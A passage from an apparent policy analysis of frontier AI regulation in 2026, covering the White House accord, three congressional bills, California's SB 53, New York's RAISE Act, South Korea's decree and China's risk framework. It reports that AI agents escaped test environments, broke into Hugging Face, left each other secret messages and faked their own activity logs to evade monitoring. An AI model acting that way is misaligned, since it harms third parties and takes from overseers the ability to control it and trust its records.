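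The administration chose another voluntary agreement. In early August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to clear up confusion about how the government would treat frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the result was a new voluntary framework, which the government did not publish. There is some justification for keeping detailed tests of biological or cyber abilities secret, since they could guide an attacker, but it is much harder to justify withholding the outline of the rules. A smaller developer that was not at the meeting cannot prepare for a threshold it has never seen, and neither Congress nor the public can judge whether the threshold is strict.

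### One accord with two names

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed a short public document. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. These are almost certainly the same document, because both articles describe a four-point text on controls and audits that the same companies signed after the same meeting. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order the same day to replace the older term.

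The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House later listed under SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
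2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The passage on hacking was a response to that summer's escapes from test environments. By then Anthropic had reported four cases, and OpenAI and then Meta had disclosed their own.

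The accord is much more specific than the 2023 commitments about who checks the company's work, and it involves the board. It is no more specific about what the checkers and the board should find unacceptable. It does not define a frontier model or set a threshold, either as a test score or as a level of harm. If a result is bad, the company should remedy the "issue".

The government has no power to enforce the accord either. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, although according to its text it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

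### The deadlines of December and January

The accord had no dates when the companies signed it. The administration supplied them through a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, lists Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members. On 3 December 2026, after the force met the six companies, the White House published a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

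| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those safeguards and, as an aim, have a committee of independent directors meet to check compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check, because anyone will be able to ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the promises remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also promised only to "aim" for the board meeting.

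Companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need any minimum standards, and those standards will be the companies' own. An auditor can report that a company follows its own rules without judging whether those rules are strict enough. Suppose one company decides to alert its board if a model completes 80 of 100 hacking tasks, and another sets its limit at 95. If both test a model that completes 85, only the first alerts its board, but an honest auditor would confirm that the controls at both companies worked.

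The signatories could close this gap themselves, because they also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. If they settled on the same tests and on which results require action, the accord would produce shared capability thresholds like those governments planned at Seoul, though companies would write them.

### The dispute over voluntary terms

The administration gives several reasons for preferring agreements to law. Trump has promised not to "stifle" AI, which he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution, and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance presented the accord as a way of working with the companies instead of regulating them. Trump also argued that outsiders would struggle to inspect such complex models, and that the Justice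 Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse them.

Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that technological progress had made the recommendations of an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus in Congress was hard to reach. The history of the compute threshold partly supports his point about obsolescence, because a law that fixed the line at 10^26 operations in 2023 would have become outdated, as the EU's number did.

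In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the document "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard of self-regulation, but warned that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, went further and wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. A supporter could add that six rivals agreed on audits and board oversight within weeks of the summer's incidents and had dates for both by December, which is faster than most laws are passed.

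Two of the accord's signatories considered it incomplete. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta used nearly the same words.

Those who want a statute argue that companies do not bear the full consequences of their mistakes. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm, because the American public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. His argument gained support on the day of the signing, when The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal warnings about security months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. The same executives might also have ignored warnings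 from a second internal team.

Defenders of the accord can answer that this is why it adds an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors. That is an improvement if the directors are willing to delay a product. But the directors owe their legal duties to the company, whose interest in a release may differ from the public's, and the accord gives the auditor no one else to report to.

Trump's argument from complexity is weaker. If a model is too complicated for outsiders to understand from a distance, they need better access and more expertise, and government testers already examine frontier models in the United States and the UK. The agencies he named can investigate a criminal who misuses a model, but they are less useful when a model breaks into a computer system without anyone telling it to, since no person may have intended a crime.

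A statute can address Johnson's objection by leaving the number to an agency and requiring regular updates, as both Biden's order and the EU's Act did. This helps only if the agency has the staff to keep up and the confidence to act, and it carries a legal risk. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws. If Congress wrote only that a regulator may block "dangerous" models, judges could end up deciding what "dangerous" means. Congress could reduce that risk by expressly authorizing the regulator to define the term and listing what it must consider.

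Competition is the strongest reason for a law. A voluntary accord leaves in place the pressure that led Anthropic to give up its promise to pause unilaterally, while a common legal threshold would bind every developer that sells in the United States, including those that never came to the White House. The law would not slow Chinese companies that sell elsewhere, which is the usual objection to it. US talks with China might eventually deal with that problem, but American developers should not be left free to undercut one another on safety in the meantime.

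Without a statute, courts will settle some of these questions after harm has occurred. Lawyers have brought a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, arguing that the models' autonomy is no defence. In its stock market prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but courts rule on one incident at a time, and a judgment may come years after the model involved was retired.

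### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

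| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor and status | Rep. Lori Trahan; revised bill | Sen. Adam Schiff; bill | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Models covered | Frontier models | Frontier models, with approval required for advanced ones | Frontier models |
| Who tests | Evaluators under a federal system | Evaluators under a federal system | Government evaluators inside the companies |
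| What stops a model | A government decision that it is dangerous | Lack of approval before release | A government decision that it is dangerous, or a limit on the growth of capabilities |
| Who decides | The federal government | The federal government | The federal government |

The most important difference between requiring approval and allowing the government to block a release arises when the evidence is unclear. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so doubt would tend to delay the release. If the government has to act to block a model, doubt favours the developer. After inconclusive results like those of Anthropic's biology trials, a regulator with the power to approve could wait for a larger trial, while one with only the power to block would need to show that the model was dangerous or let the release go ahead.

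Requiring approval has its own drawbacks. If officials will blame a regulator for a disaster but not for delaying a useful product, the regulator has a reason to be slow, and large companies can withstand delays better than small ones. The regulator would also need to examine several major models a year, each perhaps with new versions every few weeks. The EU avoided these problems by requiring notification and risk assessment but not prior approval.

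Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. This makes it the most flexible of the three, but also the least informative for a company that wants to know in advance what would get its model blocked. If the regulator published its reasons in each case, developers could gradually infer a threshold. Otherwise, its decisions would give them no more guidance than a private directive.

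The SAFE AI Act would do the most to improve measurement. Outside evaluators have often depended on what a company chooses to show them. METR, for example, could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative at Anthropic. Government evaluators working inside the company could check such evidence themselves and report it to someone with the power to act. They could become too close to the people they supervise, a familiar problem with bank examiners, so the regulator would need to rotate them.

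The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. This threshold is unusual because it applies to a rate instead of to one model. To use it, the regulator would have to choose a unit. It could choose the length of the hacking task that a model can complete, or the gain in research output that Anthropic uses, but a company could be within a limit on the first and far over a limit on the second. The evaluators would need to settle the method before a company approached the limit, or each side would pick the measure that suited it.

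The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, even where no threshold had been crossed. This directly answers the question in the Hugging Face lawsuit.

Its weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, the pace that AISI measured, it would grow about 14-fold in that time. Congress would therefore do better to write the procedure into the law and let the regulator set the test scores. The delay also strengthens the case for keeping the voluntary audits in the meantime, since a company could start them in December 2026.

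### After the November elections

In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and they take control in January 2027. AI was newly prominent in the campaign. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer judged that AI did not seem to have decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well while the industry's did poorly. It concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

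The elections changed who controls the agenda more than who can make law. Trump remains president and opposes federal legislation on AI. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate before they reach him, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Any of the three proposals would therefore need substantial Republican support, which makes the single Republican behind the SAFE AI Act more valuable than another Democratic sponsor. Bills also lapse when a Congress ends, so Trahan and Schiff will have to introduce theirs again.

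Trump could still accept a law. The accord he signed allows for later "laws or regulations", and a bill requiring the same four layers of control would be hard for him or the six companies to oppose on principle. The bill would give the audits legal force, but Congress would still have to specify the test results at which a developer must stop.

Congressional committees can act without the president's signature. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The companies' minimum standards are due about four weeks after the new members take their seats, so a committee could ask each company to produce the standards and explain where it has set its limits. It could also demand the framework that the White House agreed with developers in August, including any thresholds.

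## California and New York: thresholds of compute, revenue and harm

States passed the first binding American laws on frontier AI while Congress debated. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with such a law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that he presented it as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework.

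SB 53 sets a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, and defines catastrophe in deaths and dollars. It leaves each large developer to decide how much risk to take, but requires the developer to publish its own risk thresholds and keep to them.

### From SB 1047 to a disclosure law

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, their developers would have had to determine whether a model could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, undergo annual outside audits and maintain a kill switch. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) adds that the bill included a regulatory board and prohibitions on deployment. Developers could not have released a model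 that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, which mostly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. This limit on acceptable risk was vague, and courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" (quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). This is a familiar weakness of compute thresholds, yet SB 53 uses the same figure of 10^26 and adds a revenue threshold that spares more companies. The main change is that crossing the thresholds now triggers disclosure rather than audits and a possible ban, so their crudeness does less damage.

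After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of how California should govern the technology. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) was published in June 2025 and did not endorse any bill. It argued that because companies know the most about their models, the state should require them to publish what they know and ensure that others can check it, an approach it called "trust but verify".

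The report describes scoping thresholds as imperfect but necessary. Its main advice is for policymakers to state what they want a rule to achieve before choosing what to measure. If the aim is early warning of powerful models, training compute is a good choice, because the developer knows it in advance. If the aim is to track harm after release, the number of users may be better, since a mediocre model with 100 million users can harm more people than a highly capable one that is never released. One law may therefore need different thresholds for different duties. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted a way to change both the measure and the number when the technology changes.

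State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, drew on the report when he expanded SB 53 in July 2025, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes what appears to be an earlier draft, with outside audits starting in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow. That draft set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 100 people. The final law lowered the threshold to 50 and dropped the audits.

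Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments", meaning the safety testing and protocols that developers had already promised. This probably helped it pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and foreign rules, found that the strictest state bills had won little support, while modest ones that match industry practice had become law.

### What each line triggers

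The figures below come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute.

| Line | Figure | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | The company is a "frontier developer". It must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents, make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and not retaliate against safety staff who report dangers |
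| Revenue | More than $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates | A frontier developer becomes a "large" one. It must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarize its risk assessments with each new model, and send the state summaries of the risks from its own internal use of models, normally every three months |
| Harm | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from one incident | The risk is "catastrophic", so the framework has to address it |

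Fine-tuning and other later training count toward SB 53's compute threshold, but a company is a frontier developer only if its own computation reaches that threshold. A company that uses a little extra training to remove the safeguards from another firm's published model therefore does not qualify. The European Commission's guidelines leave a similar gap.

The revenue threshold leaves a larger gap, because the legislators did not address companies that have little revenue but frontier models. A start-up that raised $5 billion from investors, had no sales and trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations would have to publish contact details and the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, but no risk assessment. It would also have to report critical safety incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. The legislators wanted to avoid burdening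 smaller companies behind the frontier, and acknowledged in the bill that such companies might later pose catastrophic risks and need another law.

A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can bring the case. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.002% of that revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $1.5 billion.

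SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

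The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the office will publish an anonymized summary each year.

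California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after, on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It has to consider whether a company can tell early and easily that a definition covers it, and whether outsiders can verify this. These are good criteria, and training compute does well on all of them. But the department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass another law to adopt, whereas the European Commission can amend its own threshold.

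### A severity without a probability

The harm threshold is not a full risk threshold, because it specifies how severe the harm must be but not how likely. A catastrophic risk has to be "foreseeable and material", and the statute defines neither word. One developer could treat a one in 1,000 chance of 51 deaths as material, while another could ignore anything below one in 20. British aviation regulators, in contrast, set severity and probability together.

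The definition also excludes some harms large enough to meet its numerical thresholds. The harm must come from a single incident, so 300 separate thefts of $5 million each would not count, although they total $1.5 billion. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight", so an equally destructive attack in which a gang directed the model might not count unless the model had also escaped the gang's control. The law also covers unsupervised crimes, a model that gives "expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that evades the control of its developer or user. It excludes information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion answers one question about baselines better than most company frameworks do, because a developer cannot excuse its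 model's help by showing that a rival's model gives the same help.

### A weak threshold, faithfully kept

A large developer's framework must describe, among other things, how the company defines its capability thresholds, tests for them, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and secures its unreleased weights. The company must then comply with the framework. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures but requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

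A hypothetical company with $2 billion in revenue writes that it will add safeguards against biological misuse if at least nine in ten novices can complete a set of laboratory tasks with its model's help. In its trial, six in ten succeed, compared with one in ten without the model. The company publishes the threshold and the result, states that no outsider took part, and releases the model without extra safeguards. The attorney general would have few grounds to sue, because the company described its approach, followed it and told the truth.

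Company B sets its threshold at three in ten. Four in ten novices succeed with its model, and under commercial pressure the company releases it without the safeguards it promised. Company B has broken the law and faces a fine of up to $1 million, even though its model is the safer of the two.

Both companies would minimize their legal risk by promising as little as possible. A company could also lower its standards later without official approval, as long as it published the changed framework and a justification within 30 days. Under these rules, a developer could drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

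Publication still has some value. Before SB 53, Company A could have kept its threshold and its trial private. Now customers, insurers and journalists can compare its published framework with Company B's, and injured people could use it in court as evidence that Company A knew what its model could do. If the company sold the model in Europe, the AI Office could tell it that nine in ten was too lax, but no California official has that power. Stanford Law School concluded that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". That is accurate about the framework, but the law also requires large developers to publish summaries of their test results.

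AEI defends mandated transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing a fixed test score into law, but not against letting an agency judge whether a company's own threshold is adequate.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, the bill would have prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments, which they passed in early 2026. The amendments removed the prohibition and replaced most of the text with California's.

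| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Compute line | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Revenue line | More than $500 million | The same |
| Harm line | More than 50 people or $1 billion | The same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who oversees developers | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
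| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The deadline will matter immediately, because a developer that operates in both states will have to report to New York 12 days before its California report is due. The new office may matter more in the long run, because it can make rules as well as collect reports, and the Department of Financial Services already supervises banks and insurers. California's emergency office mainly receives information. If New York's officials used their powers to ask for more detail about thresholds, Company A would at least have to explain its choices to them. But they could not ban its model, because the amendments removed the only provision that made a level of risk unlawful.

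### The Hugging Face break-in

SB 53 had been in force for less than seven months when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. KQED reported that the law also expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

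The exclusion is narrower than that, because it applies only to the deception category and only to tests designed to elicit deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Later in August, outside investigators reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. The duty to report would then have depended on whether the episode showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the statute does not define. The state could reasonably have decided that the episode showed no such increase, but Snow gave his answer before the investigators published their findings.

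Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right about reporting, because the bill required developers to report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It is much less certain that the bill would have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, argued that it would have started work on mandatory audits and required companies to do more to guard against loss of control. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had opposed the bill, said they had no regrets, and Khanna still prefers federal regulation.

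A report to the state would not have guaranteed a proper investigation either. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require developers to report incidents, but not to carry out any particular inquiry or preserve particular evidence. OpenAI chose to let outsiders investigate, and it set the terms. It limited their review to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened his own investigation, and in November the state sued OpenAI over the attack.

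### Compliance in the first year

At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because the state has no systematic way to check compliance.

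The first prominent complaint came from the Midas Project, a watchdog group outside government. It alleged in September that OpenAI had released its latest models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This is an allegation rather than a finding, but the group could make it only because OpenAI had published its commitments, which is how Wiener and Newsom meant the law to work. Outsiders can notice a missing document much more easily than a badly designed test.

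The fullest study of the law so far is by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in November. They see SB 53 as a way out of an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts too early may entrench bad rules, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law is meant to produce evidence for later rules. They call it a "critical first step" that should not be the last one, and conclude that California still needs to:

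- strengthen the organizations and methods available for evaluating models;
- make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents;
- prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research.

They also identify decisions that California has yet to settle in practice, such as which companies to cover, how detailed a framework must be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. Requiring detail would help in a case like Company A's. If officials made companies explain why they set each threshold where they did, Company A would have to publicly justify a threshold of nine in ten.

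Several of the writers helped create the design they are judging. Scott Singer was a lead writer of the 2025 California report, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was one of its three leaders. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, another member of the writing group works at the state's emergency office, and one of the advisers has moved to OpenAI. They are clearly experts and they disclose these moves, but their general approval of "trust but verify" is weaker evidence than their admission of its gaps.

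### Plans to tighten the law

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047. But in August 2026, a month after disclosing the break-in, it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

California then adopted what the governor's office called the country's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The new laws create a system for certifying auditors, but the full registry need not operate until January 2029, and no developer has to submit a model yet, as de Boer points out in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. Developers could release several more generations of models before the registry has to be running.

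On 18 November Newsom went further, recommending independent testing during training, development and deployment, broader incident reporting, and a state power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The bill he vetoed in 2024 included audits and a kill switch. He also wants the state to be able to cap recursive self-improvement, which would raise the same measurement problem as the growth limits in the SAFE AI Act.

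The most important recommendation for companies like Company A is a set of baseline safety standards for all AI developers. If the legislature wrote a minimum capability threshold into those standards, or let an agency set one, a developer could no longer comply with the law by keeping a weak promise. Applying the standards to all developers would also close the gap for start-ups without revenue, but it could burden small firms whose models pose no serious danger, a burden the compute and revenue thresholds were meant to prevent. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, when the Department of Technology's first advice on the definitions is also due.

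## South Korea and China: a number in a decree and a framework of risk levels

South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, put a compute threshold into binding rules in January 2026. The threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the same as California's, but a model must also meet two other conditions before any duty applies. When the rules took effect, the government said that no model in the world met all three conditions. China has no compute threshold. Its ministries issue binding rules for particular kinds of AI service, and a standards committee publishes a voluntary framework that sorts risks into levels.

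### The Korean Act and its decree

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. According to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), the law regulates only three areas: "high-impact" AI, which covers sensitive uses such as recruitment and loan decisions; transparency about generative AI; and "high-performance" AI, the Korean term for frontier models.

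The Act left the compute figure to the government. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes four layers of documents. The Act creates the duties, an enforcement decree sets the thresholds, ministerial notices specify what companies must document and file, and non-binding guidelines provide checklists and forms. The government can therefore change the figure by amending the decree, whereas California's legislature would have to pass another law to change its own.

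Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives the threshold as a cumulative total of at least 10^26 operations in training. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes it as operations per second, but that would be a computer's speed, and the decree counts a total. A draft notice from 2025 already combined this figure with what Baker Botts calls risk-based criteria. In the final version, a model must also use the most advanced AI technology of its time, and its risks must be capable of affecting life, physical safety or fundamental rights broadly and seriously. Four invented models show how the conditions combine:

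| Training compute | Most advanced technology? | Broad and serious risk? | Safety duties in Korea? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No, though the EU's would apply |
| 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 × 10^26 | No, rivals have moved ahead | Yes | No |
| 2 × 10^26 | Yes | No, it only predicts the weather | No |

Korea's technology condition exempts models that are above the 10^26 compute threshold but no longer near the frontier, without anyone having to change the number. Because Korea's extra conditions can only exclude models that exceed the threshold, they don't cover a dangerous model below it, which the European Commission could designate.

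A company with a high-performance model must identify, assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life, and set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must then submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act does not specify a level of risk at which a model must stay off the market, so the Korean threshold, like the EU's, determines only which models these requirements cover.

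The Act is less clear about who carries these duties when one company builds on another's model. Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, explains that the Act distinguishes developers, who make and provide AI, from deployers, who offer products that use it. But IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that the Act gives "scant detail" on which companies in the supply chain each requirement covers. A Korean bank that builds an assistant on an American company's frontier model, for example, could not do that company's risk assessment, because the bank would not have access to the training process or the internal tests.

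### Light enforcement and an empty category

The ministry first orders a company to correct a violation. A company that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won, about $20,000, which is trivial for any developer that can afford a training run of this size. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year on fines, so no company will face one before late January 2027.

The government's statement that no existing model in Korea or abroad qualified is harder to explain. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that Grok 3 had passed 10^26 operations almost a year earlier. Either the ministry did not accept such estimates, or it thought that the models above the threshold failed one of the other two conditions. The rules do not require the ministry to publish its reasoning for each model, so a developer with a similar model cannot learn from the decision.

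Jie reports that officials described the safety duties for frontier AI as a world first. However, the EU's duties for such models had applied since August 2025, though without enforcement, and California's law had been in force for three weeks.

### The ministry's reasons and its critics

The law is "designed primarily to foster growth in the domestic AI sector", with baseline safeguards added, according to a Korea Herald report quoted in Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. The ministry gave similar reasons for the draft decree in September 2025, which Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists as promoting AI development, reducing uncertainty and compliance burdens, and balancing global regulatory trends against the realities of Korean industry. A high threshold with extra conditions suits all these aims. Korea can point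 to rules for frontier AI like those of other governments, and Korean developers, which train smaller models than the leading American companies, do not have to do anything yet.

Industry groups still thought the rules went too far. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a US think tank that generally favours light regulation, called the compute threshold a blunt obligation and criticized "process-heavy reporting rather than performance-based oversight". The complaint about the threshold is fair, though the ministry's two further conditions partly address it. The complaint about reporting is less convincing for frontier models, because the ministry would have to specify which test results are acceptable, and no government has yet managed to do that for biological weapons or cyberattacks.

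CCIA (2025), an association of technology companies, asked the ministry to define its terms more precisely, and was especially worried about how officials would decide which systems are high-impact. The Stimson Center found that the terms "high-performance" and "high-impact" also cause confusion, because they sound alike but trigger different articles of the Act, and one system can be both. A hospital tool built on a frontier model could therefore face two sets of duties.

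Korean human rights lawyers and civil society groups objected that the law does too little for people whom AI might harm. The small fines, the grace period and a frontier category that contains no models support their view. The ministry can reply that the procedure is in place before any Korean company needs it, and that companies know what they will have to file. This is an advantage over legislating after an accident, provided the ministry recognizes the first qualifying model when it appears.

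Foreign developers have to watch for that moment too, because the Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market. In *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the US International Trade Administration advises American companies to check their compliance before launching a product in Korea, especially if it involves large-scale advanced AI.

### China's binding rules

China regulates AI mainly through rules for particular services. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) lists measures on generative AI services, the labelling of AI-generated content, human-like interaction and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). Developers must also file large models with the authorities before offering them to the public.

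The measures on human-like interaction date from April 2026 and cover services such as AI companions. A draft from December 2025 would have required a safety assessment once a service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. These thresholds set the scope of the requirement by number of users, so a model that could help build a weapon would stay below both if only a few hundred people used it.

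In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and two other government bodies issued opinions on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes this as the first time China has systematically treated agents as a separate subject of governance. Such opinions direct officials and tell industry what to expect, but usually carry no penalties of their own. None of these measures sets a level of dangerous capability at which a developer must stop.

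The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, in 2024, suggested that developers should register systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", in the words of LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework*. The framework gave no figure for this threshold.

### Risk levels in the official framework

The framework comes from TC260, a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. The Cyberspace Administration guides the work. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says the yearly updates help the agency keep its influence over AI policy.

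Version 2.0, from September 2025, introduced principles for grading risk, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains. An assessor considers three things:

- the application scenario, meaning where people use the system and what depends on it;
- the system's level of intelligence, including how independently it acts;
- the scale of its use.

The result is one of five levels, from low risk to extremely serious risk. The grading is qualitative and does not use a probability of harm or an amount of computation.

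Suppose three Chinese companies build products on the same model. The first recommends films to 50 million people. The second answers medical questions for two million. The third runs an agent that controls part of a province's electricity grid and has a single customer. A compute threshold would treat the model the same way in all three cases. Under the framework, the film service would probably rank low despite its size, and the grid agent high despite having one user. This is sensible for accidents, because the damage depends on what the system controls.

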